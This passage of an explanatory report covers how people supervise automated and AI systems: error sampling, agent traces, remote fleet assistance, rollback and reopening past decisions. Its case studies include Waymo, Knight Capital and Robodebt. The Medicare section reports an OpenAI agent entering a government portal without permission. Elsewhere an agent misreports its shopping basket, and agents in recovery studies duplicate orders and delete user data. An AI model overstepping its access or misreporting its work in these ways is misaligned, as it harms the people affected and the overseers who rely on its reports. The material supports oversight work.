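All these figures are correct only if a reviewer recognises every real error, including the one that comes after 22 false alarms. Attention fades over a shift like that, so the true results would be worse.

### What a random sample can find

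Suppose a software update introduces a new fault that affects 1 in 500 decisions, and the detector doesn't react to it. Reviewers might still find it by checking decisions at random. By the formula used earlier for clean checks, a sample of 200 has about a 33 per cent chance of including at least one faulty decision:

1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

To have a 95 per cent chance, reviewers need about 1,500 decisions, which take 50 hours at two minutes each.

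The required sample hardly grows with the number of decisions. Checking 1,500 decisions works about as well for a system that makes ten million a day as for one that makes 100,000, so sampling is one of the few kinds of supervision that can keep up as a system gets busier. But the harm done before the fault is found does grow. Reviewers who check 200 decisions a day need eight days to reach a 96 per cent chance of finding the fault, and by then the smaller system has made 1,600 faulty decisions and the larger one 160,000.

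The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every faulty decision they review. If they recognise only half, they need to review about 3,000 cases. The bank can measure the share they recognise by placing known errors, called seeded faults, among real cases.

Random samples are much worse at finding the few errors that a good detector misses. The bank's detector misses ten errors a day among almost 98,000 decisions without an alert. A random sample of 1,500 of those decisions has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors.

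Risk-weighted sampling makes reviewers more likely to find a fault by checking more of the decisions where errors are more likely or more serious. Suppose 5,000 of the day's 100,000 payments go to new recipients, and these include 150 of the 200 faulty decisions. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten payments to new recipients. If reviewers instead check 100 payments to new recipients and 100 others, their chance of finding the fault rises from 33 to 95 per cent with the same number of checks.

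The weighted sample helps only if the bank guesses correctly where the risk is. If all 200 faulty decisions are among the other 95,000 payments, it has only a 19 per cent chance of finding one, which is worse than a random sample. Drawing the whole sample from the suspicious group would be reckless, because the bank would then never find out that its guess was wrong.

Reviewers also need to correct for the weighting when they estimate the overall error rate from a weighted sample. Each sampled payment to a new recipient stands for 50 payments, and each of the others stands for 950. If reviewers find three errors among the new recipients and none elsewhere, the best estimate is 150 errors a day, or 0.15 per cent. Dividing three by 200 would give 1.5 per cent, which is ten times too high.

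### Trends across many decisions

To find faults that show up only across many decisions, a supervisor needs charts of how often the system refuses, approves or pays, and for whom. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a day and usually refuses 20 per cent. Chance alone typically moves the daily rate by about 0.13 percentage points, so a rise to 20.5 per cent would be a clear warning. But if a fault raises refusals from 20 to 30 per cent in a single region with 500 applicants, the 50 extra refusals raise the overall rate by 0.05 points, which is too little to notice. The jump would be obvious on a separate chart for that region, where chance typically moves the rate by about 1.8 points.

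The lender could draw a chart for every region, age group and type of loan, but this brings back the problem of false alarms. If the rule for flagging changes gives each chart a false alarm about one day in 400, 1,000 charts will produce two or three a day. A supervisor could manage that, but not the 250 a day that 100,000 charts would produce.

A chart can't show why a refusal rate has changed. Refusals may rise because the model has a fault or because more people with large debts have applied, so a change is mainly a reason to review a sample of cases from the affected group. Errors can also leave the rate unchanged, as when the system refuses 100 applicants it should have approved and approves 100 it should have refused.

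### Reading what an agent did

Checking a sampled case takes longer when an AI agent did the work, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. Reviewers usually use a trace, which records the agent's plan and actions and often includes screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

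In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and checked the results with the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked only at the final result.

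Another participant asked for a pizza with side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Zhu and Cai argue that people should be able to check an agent's success and side effects with evidence other than the model's own account. Here, that evidence was the basket. A company whose agents issue refunds could likewise automatically compare the agents' traces with the payment records.

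The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. "Flowchart" showed the agent's steps as a diagram. "Citation" explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick for each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For each design, people judged two wrong answers and one right one:

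| Design | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 per cent | 57 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52 per cent | 63 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65 per cent | 77 per cent | 8.7 minutes |

People did different tasks with each design, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A diagram of sensible steps can reassure someone even when the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

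For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from the right answers.

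When people found an error, they did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the difference in time could easily be due to chance, and the difference in confidence is only just larger than chance might explain.

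The ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it had not. The participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

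Reviewing a sample of 200 of an agent's tasks takes more than 12 hours at about 221 seconds per task, the average with the new display. If reviewers recognise only 13 errors in 24, then with a sample of that size their chance of finding a fault that affects 1 task in 500 drops from 33 to about 20 per cent. A clearer display is therefore no reason to review fewer tasks. Listing an agent's assumptions still seems worthwhile, since participants praised the lists and two used them to find errors in the second study.

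### How many systems one person can look after

Some supervisors oversee robots, drones or vehicles that mostly run by themselves and occasionally need help. Fan-out is the number of such systems that one person can handle. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) studied this number for people who control several robots.

The calculation needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to help it. If a delivery robot can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the supervisor can help five others while the first one runs. Counting the first robot, she can look after six:

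fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

This is optimistic because it leaves no time for waiting. Two robots may need help at once, and the supervisor needs a moment to notice a request and work out what the robot was doing. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, corrected the formula by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

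With one minute of waiting, the result falls to 4.3, so the supervisor should have four robots.

Both formulas use average times, and a shared disturbance changes those averages for every robot at once. If snow covers the pavements and each robot can run for only two minutes alone, the simple formula gives 2 ÷ 2 + 1, or two robots per supervisor. A supervisor who still has six can help each one only once every 12 minutes, so each robot runs for two minutes, waits for eight and then gets two minutes of help. Most of the robots are standing still at any moment, even though every robot and every person may be working as intended.

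### Waymo's San Francisco outage

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

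Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Waymo says that these agents don't continuously monitor any vehicle, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the cars. The agents respond to requests from the cars, whose software can reject their advice. Each request is an alert raised by the car, so an agent who sees only requests won't notice a mistake that the car makes with high confidence.

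Waymo hasn't published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes, but a hypothetical example shows how much the number of cars one agent can serve depends on how often they request help. If each answer takes one minute and each car runs for 42 minutes between requests, one agent can serve 43 cars. If each car runs for only five minutes between requests, the agent can serve six.

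At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said requests had overloaded the system by the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars had entered the area, so there were about two stoppages per car. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

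The disturbance also blocked the channel outsiders used to report trouble. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5.46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which is based on the messages. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. An organisation that relies on outsiders to report faults should therefore expect those reports to arrive all at once, when its staff are busiest.

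Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rule was a decision parameter that became unsuitable as the fleet grew. Waymo mainly responded by giving cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This lengthens neglect time in the formula, which can help more than hiring, since a tenfold rise in requests would otherwise require about ten times as many agents. But fewer requests also mean less human checking, so Waymo had to be confident that the cars could assess dark junctions correctly.

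Cummings told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also wanted operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size. This makes sense because a small fleet's good record is weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of cars need help at once.

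The next disturbance to affect several cars at once was flooding, and better information about power cuts didn't help with that. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company stopped all service in the city before further storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Passengers couldn't get Waymo's taxis, but the remote agents didn't face another surge of requests from stranded cars.

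### The Medicare portal and the cost of late detection

People on the street could see Waymo's trouble within hours, but a fault that nobody sees can last for months. The time to notice it is then by far the largest term in the timing condition. This happened after an AI agent entered an Australian government website without permission in June 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents the government released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for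 the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Neither organisation appears to have noticed the access when it happened. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found it during a review begun partly because of a separate incident in July, which involved unauthorised access to the AI platform Hugging Face. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

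The known harm was limited. The portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But for almost three months, the agency had no warning that its portal was vulnerable. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late notice, and the government set up a task force to investigate and check whether its network security was adequate. Three other government health-related websites may also have been affected. Information Age writes that the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

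Better detection would have shortened only part of the delay. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. During those 29 days, more than a third of the total, OpenAI already had the information. An organisation can shorten this second delay by deciding beforehand whom to notify, how soon, and through which monitored channel. It also has to keep its records long enough to search them. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, its August review could not have found what happened in June.

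## Stopping a system, undoing its actions and reopening past decisions

A supervisor who finds a fault has to stop the fault from doing more harm and then deal with what the system has already done, which may include thousands of decisions nobody has looked at. An organisation should prepare for both tasks, because a fast system can do a lot of damage while people work out what to do.

### Six ways to intervene

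Suppose the shop's refund agent starts paying claims it should refuse. The manager can pause the agent and let claims wait, stop it altogether, or limit how many claims it handles per hour. She can also remove its permission to pay more than £10, have her staff take over the claims, or override a single refund.

Each intervention needs a safe state, a condition that the system and everything it controls can stay in without causing serious harm. Stopping a system that has no safe state can be worse than letting it run.

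| Intervention | Safe state it needs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A queue that can hold waiting cases, with no action half finished | Urgent cases wait, and the facts may have changed by the time the system resumes |
| Stop | A condition that needs no further control, such as a car parked off the road | People lose a service that may have been working well for most of them |
| Slow down | A speed at which people can check the decisions | A backlog builds up, and the fault continues at a lower rate |
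| Narrow permissions | A smaller set of actions that still lets the system finish its tasks or hand them over | Tasks stop halfway |
| Take over | A trained person who knows the current situation and has working controls | The person makes mistakes during the handover or can't keep up |
| Override one decision | A better decision that takes effect before other actions depend on the old one | The override may be wrong, and the fault still affects other cases |

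Software that sorts documents can stop at almost any moment, but an aircraft in flight still needs someone to fly it. When Waymo halted its service during the San Francisco outage, stranded cars kept blocking streets until people moved them. Stopping an office system can also leave work unfinished. If the manager removes the refund agent's permission to pay just after it has cancelled an order, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The manager should therefore let the agent finish such tasks or pass them to her staff.

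A stop control should block the agent's access to the payment tool, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can intervene only if she understands when she needs to act and has the control to do so. At the trading firm Knight Capital, staff had control of the system but misunderstood what was wrong with it.

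### Knight Capital

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described Knight Capital's failure of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace "Power Peg", an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked his work, so the flag still activated Power Peg on that server.

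Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg. The server that the technician had missed would therefore keep trading long after it had bought or sold what the customer wanted.

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

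Senior staff soon saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. Their monitoring program didn't display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

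In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

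Restoring the old version is often sensible when new software fails. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked because the company restored a complete earlier version. Knight, however, restored the old code while its orders still used the flag in the new way. A rollback has to restore all the parts that depend on each other, or it may create a combination nobody has tested.

Knight's repair did harm because the diagnosis was wrong, but the firm could have disconnected the router from the market without knowing what was wrong. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to do this. Without such guidance, an employee has to decide within minutes whether to cut off customers whose orders may be valid. A firm can decide in advance, for example, that staff should disconnect the router if it trades more shares than customers ordered, and investigate afterwards.

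Software could also have applied that rule. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would stop trading. The firm's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would probably have halted trading within the first minute.

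Disconnecting the router stopped the faulty orders but left Knight holding billions of dollars' worth of positions. The trades had also given some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and others better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### How to undo an action

Engineers have four main ways to limit or repair the effects of a wrong action:

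- **Saved state.** The system records how things stood before the action and can return to that state.
- **Late commit.** The system prepares a change but holds it back until someone, or a program, confirms it.
- **Compensating action.** The system takes another action to offset the original one, such as a refund for a payment.
- **Damage limit.** The system restricts actions that nobody can undo, for example by capping a payment or withholding permission to send emails.

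Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for using these methods to supervise language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to check what an agent has done than to check the code it is about to run. For example, a baker will probably learn more by tasting a cake than by checking the recipe. They accept that checking the process might be better for an audit report. Checking afterwards is safe only if people can undo what the agent did or know that the damage is limited.

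Patil and colleagues built a program that lets users choose between two kinds of undo. With "versioning", the program keeps an earlier copy of a file or holds a database change open until the user confirms it. This reliably restores the data, but copies take up space and other users may have to wait. With "reversal", the change takes effect immediately, so nobody has to wait, and the program runs an opposite operation if the user objects. A language model may have written that operation, however, and it could be wrong.

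The program tests a database reversal before the user relies on it. Copying a large database would take too many resources, so the model creates a very small imitation. A reversal could pass this test and still fail on the real data. Developers who need a guarantee can instead supply their own list of actions and matching undo operations, and allow the agent to use only those.

Even a correct undo operation may not repair the effect on people. An agent can delete a message it sent to a colleague, but she may already have read it and acted on it. Other actions have no undo operation. Patil and colleagues point out that nobody can unsend an email once some time has passed, so they suggest limiting the damage, for instance by allowing an agent to read emails but not send them.

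*GoEX* is mainly a design proposal. Later systems develop its ideas and have been tested more. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a computer failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to its team. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. Cordon makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and checks the whole task before releasing anything.

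In 45 risky tasks, Cordon intercepted every violation before it took effect, while adaptations of existing defences intercepted 14. Its median rollback took about four milliseconds, and tasks passed all 15 checks that they could resume afterwards. Those rollback tests used only five scripted sequences, so they are weak evidence of how Cordon would handle an unpredictable agent. Rollback is this fast because the changes haven't left Cordon's control. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only record what happened and help compensate for the effects.

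Some tasks can't wait in an outbox because the agent needs a real reply before it can continue. For these, several systems prepare compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans them when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails, while STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. POLAR plans the recovery before a person approves the task, so that the person can inspect the recovery plan too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. Its rollback works only if those actions exist and succeed.

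### An agent books a trip

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a holiday booking to explain why one task can need several kinds of undo. In this version of it, the hotel's cancellation fee is £40:

| Step | Kind | What happens if the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a draft itinerary | Reversible | The agent restores the previous draft |
| 2. Reserve a refundable flight | Compensable | It cancels the flight and gets the money back |
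| 3. Reserve a hotel room | Compensable, at a cost | It cancels the room and pays £40 |
| 4. Reserve a car | Compensable | It cancels the car without charge |
| 5. Email the details to the travellers | Final | Nobody can recall the email |

Atomix lets the agent make the reservations immediately because it needs real confirmations, but holds back the email until the whole task can go ahead. If no car is available, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, restores the draft and discards the email. The failure costs £40, and nobody receives wrong information. If the email had already gone out, the agent could send a correction, but that would help only travellers who read it in time.

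The system should also leave the step that can't be undone until last. Checking for a car before booking the hotel would have avoided the fee. Tasks with two such steps are harder, because one may succeed and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software outside the services involved can't prevent this.

The connection may also drop after the hotel accepts the booking but before the agent receives the confirmation. The agent might then try again and book a second room, or assume the booking failed and leave the family paying for a room they don't know about. Before doing either, it should check whether the booking exists in the hotel's system. It could also attach the same unique reference, called an idempotency key, to both attempts, so that a hotel system that recognises the reference ignores the duplicate.

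### How well agents recover

Until recently, researchers proposed rollback far more often than they measured it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other data over time, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works and found no measurements of recovery.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks in which each of the agent's tool calls had a 30 per cent chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 tasks (57 per cent) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. With a simpler method that restored a saved state and replayed the steps, it completed 16 (53 per cent). The other methods succeeded in 0 to 7 per cent of tasks. The fault rate was deliberately high, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

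A separate test showed more clearly why Atomix holds back final actions. In 500 trials, something went wrong that should have stopped an email from going out:

| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods did equally well, but their developers had to write more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the result depends on labelling actions correctly. The list of final actions is a decision parameter, and someone should check it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

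*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied lost confirmations like the one from the hotel. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task. Agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. When the confirmation got lost, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicates in 53 per cent of trials.

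Agents recovered about 53 per cent of the time with idempotency keys and 43 per cent without, but this difference could be due to chance. Only three of the 12 services in the test recognised the keys, and on those three the agents recovered every time and produced no duplicates. A buyer should therefore ask which services recognise the keys, as well as whether the agent sends them. The main study used two small language models, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ability and recovery in newer commercial models.

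In both studies, the researchers created the faults. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, instead looked at failures that happened naturally when agents wrote code for simulated shopping, email and other services. Sometimes the code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did something harmful. This implies a rate of about 25 per cent across the larger collection of records they had sampled from, though given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 16 and 34 per cent.

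Twenty of the 30 agents repeated an action, such as placing the same order again. Four deleted data the user already had, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product the user hadn't asked for. The damage remained at the end of the task in all 30 cases. A program that searched for repeated actions found 75 per cent of the duplicates but only 41 per cent of all the harm, so Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the final state with what the user asked for.

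Over half of the 143 cases came from one small model, and many of the rest came from older models, so the rate may not apply to current agents. The agents also had no special undo system. But such a system would have to identify which actions had taken effect, and this may not be possible when the agent receives only an error message.

People may also disagree about what a good repair is. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that people's preferences varied with the situation. After an agent has shared a private file, for example, quickly finding out who opened it may matter more than returning the computer to its previous state. Training a model on people's preferences improved the repairs. The paper also introduced 50 test scenarios, including exposed personal data and lost files.

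### Reopening past decisions

Undoing an action repairs one case. When a parameter turns out to be wrong, every decision made under it is suspect, including those nobody complained about. Reopening those decisions takes four steps:

| Step | What the organisation does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify cases | Finds every decision that the parameter could have affected | The parameter's version and the inputs for each decision |
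| Decide again | Applies the corrected parameter to the facts at the time | The original evidence, with dates |
| Notify | Tells people what was wrong and what will change | Current contact details |
| Repair | Returns money, restores services and corrects records elsewhere | Payments, fees and the names of anyone who received the decision |

If the mistake was a cut-off, replaying past decisions can narrow the search for affected people, because only those between the old and new values would get a different answer. If the inputs were wrong, a replay would reproduce the error, so the organisation needs new evidence. It should also look for people who changed their behaviour because of the decision, such as someone who took an expensive loan after a bank wrongly refused her.

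### Robodebt

Australia had to reopen hundreds of thousands of decisions after its Income Compliance Program, known as Robodebt, wrongly accused people of owing money to the welfare system. The government had raised these debts between July 2015 and November 2019 using averaged income data from the tax office, according to Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt*. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

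Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the averaging rule, she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, so she seemed to owe money even though she had reported her income correctly. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

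The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government thus continued for almost three years after people had publicly pointed out the problem, while Knight's staff had less than an hour to recognise their mistake. Better monitoring would not have been enough without someone willing to use the power to stop the scheme.

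Finding the affected people took months. InDaily's *Tax office rips $200m from returns over claimed Centrelink debts* (2019) reports that in December 2019 the agency still didn't know how much it might have to repay. Its reviews had concluded that more than 734,000 people had been overpaid, and an unknown share of those conclusions relied on averaging. The agency assigned 750 staff to list by hand the people who might be owed money. If every debt record had stated how the income figure was calculated, a computer might have produced most of that list.

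On 29 May 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*. The government put the refunds at A$721 million, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to refund $721 million in robo-debts*, and also promised to return interest and recovery fees. The New Daily (2020) reports that 373,000 people were due refunds, an average of about A$1,900 each.

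A Senate inquiry, in *Accountability and justice*, later estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued around 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million.

Cancelling all debts that relied even partly on averaging was simpler than collecting old payslips and calculating each person's true entitlement. It may have forgiven some money that people owed, but asking hundreds of thousands of people for more evidence would have put the burden on them again. The agency paid most refunds between July and November 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds*. A small number of people still hadn't received theirs because the agency lacked their current contact or bank details. The Ombudsman also examined whether the agency was identifying and refunding debts fairly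 and transparently (*Own motion investigation into Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, 2021). An outside check is useful because an organisation that misjudged the original decisions may also misjudge who deserves a correction.

### Does easy reversal justify faster automation?

Patil and colleagues' argument is strongest where an action affects only data that the organisation controls. If the owner of a file can restore it the same day an agent wrongly renames it, asking her to approve every change beforehand would waste time. She can also judge a change better by seeing the result than by reading a proposal.

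But people can reverse only the errors they find. Suppose an agency automates 100,000 decisions and saves £2 on each, or £200,000 in total. The change causes 1,000 extra errors. Each error that someone finds costs £20 to reverse and leaves £30 of harm, such as a bank charge. Each error that nobody finds costs the person affected £500:

| Share of errors found | Cost of errors that people find | Cost of errors that nobody finds | Total harm and cost |
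|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | £25,000 | £250,000 | £275,000 |
| 90 per cent | £45,000 | £50,000 | £95,000 |

If the agency finds half of the errors, automation does more harm than good. Making reversal free would reduce the total only to £265,000, still more than the agency saves. Finding 90 per cent of the errors makes automation worthwhile, even at the original cost of reversal. An agency that wants to decide faster should therefore first improve how it finds errors.

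The agency might still get the calculation wrong by leaving out harm to other people, who pay the bank charges and go without money they need while the agency keeps the £200,000. Zhu and Cai point out that people affected by a system may never have chosen to use it, so they need their own ways to learn about a decision, challenge it and get a remedy.

Refunds can't undo some of the harm. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's finding that Robodebt had left people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Delay can also make repair impossible. In a separate case, about 2,700 people who were owed refunds by the Australian agency died before anyone identified the problem, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*.

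Zhu and Cai recommend widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of safe recovery, and they note that researchers often test recovery in environments they can reset. A shop could get better evidence by tracing some of its agent's real mistakes and recording how long staff took to find them, whether the reversal worked and what the customer had lost by then. If most customers got their money back before the loss mattered to them, the shop has good reason to let the agent handle similar refunds without approval. That evidence would not support letting the agent close customers' accounts.

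## Why supervisors miss errors and what helps

Supervisors often miss visible errors, even ones they could easily reverse. Much of this comes from automation bias, attention that fades during long watches, and skills lost through disuse. Distinguishing these causes helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A well-rested supervisor can still defer to the machine, and a sceptical one may have forgotten how to do the job herself. All three problems tend to get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

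### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to two kinds of error. A fraud analyst makes an error of omission if she misses a suspicious payment because the filter raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she confirms a block even though the customer has sent proof that the payment is legitimate.

Expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias. In an experiment described in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that training can reduce automation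 bias but not eliminate it.

A reliable system strengthens the bias, partly because deferring to it usually makes sense. Suppose a reviewer judges 95 per cent of payments correctly. If the system gets 100 payments in 1,000 wrong, she disagrees with it 140 times and is right 95 times. If the system gets only one in 1,000 wrong, she disagrees about 51 times and is right about once. She will soon learn that her doubts are usually mistaken, and she may ignore them when the system makes a serious error. Her doubts are more useful when she can base them on information the system doesn't have, such as a phone call to the customer.

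### Attention during long watches

In the Second World War, radar operators on eight-hour shifts began to miss many targets fairly soon. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours and report occasional signals. In the experiments he published in 1948, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

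Bainbridge (1983) went further in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial control rooms. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A 10 per cent decline is modest, so half an hour is better treated as a warning than as an exact limit. Bainbridge also doubted the common remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

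The more reliable a system is, the fewer errors its reviewers come across. A reviewer who reads 200 decisions a day will come across two errors a day on average if the system gets 1 in 100 wrong, but only one every 50 working days if it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. In their review of research on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list reliability, consistency and workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

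### Skills lost through disuse

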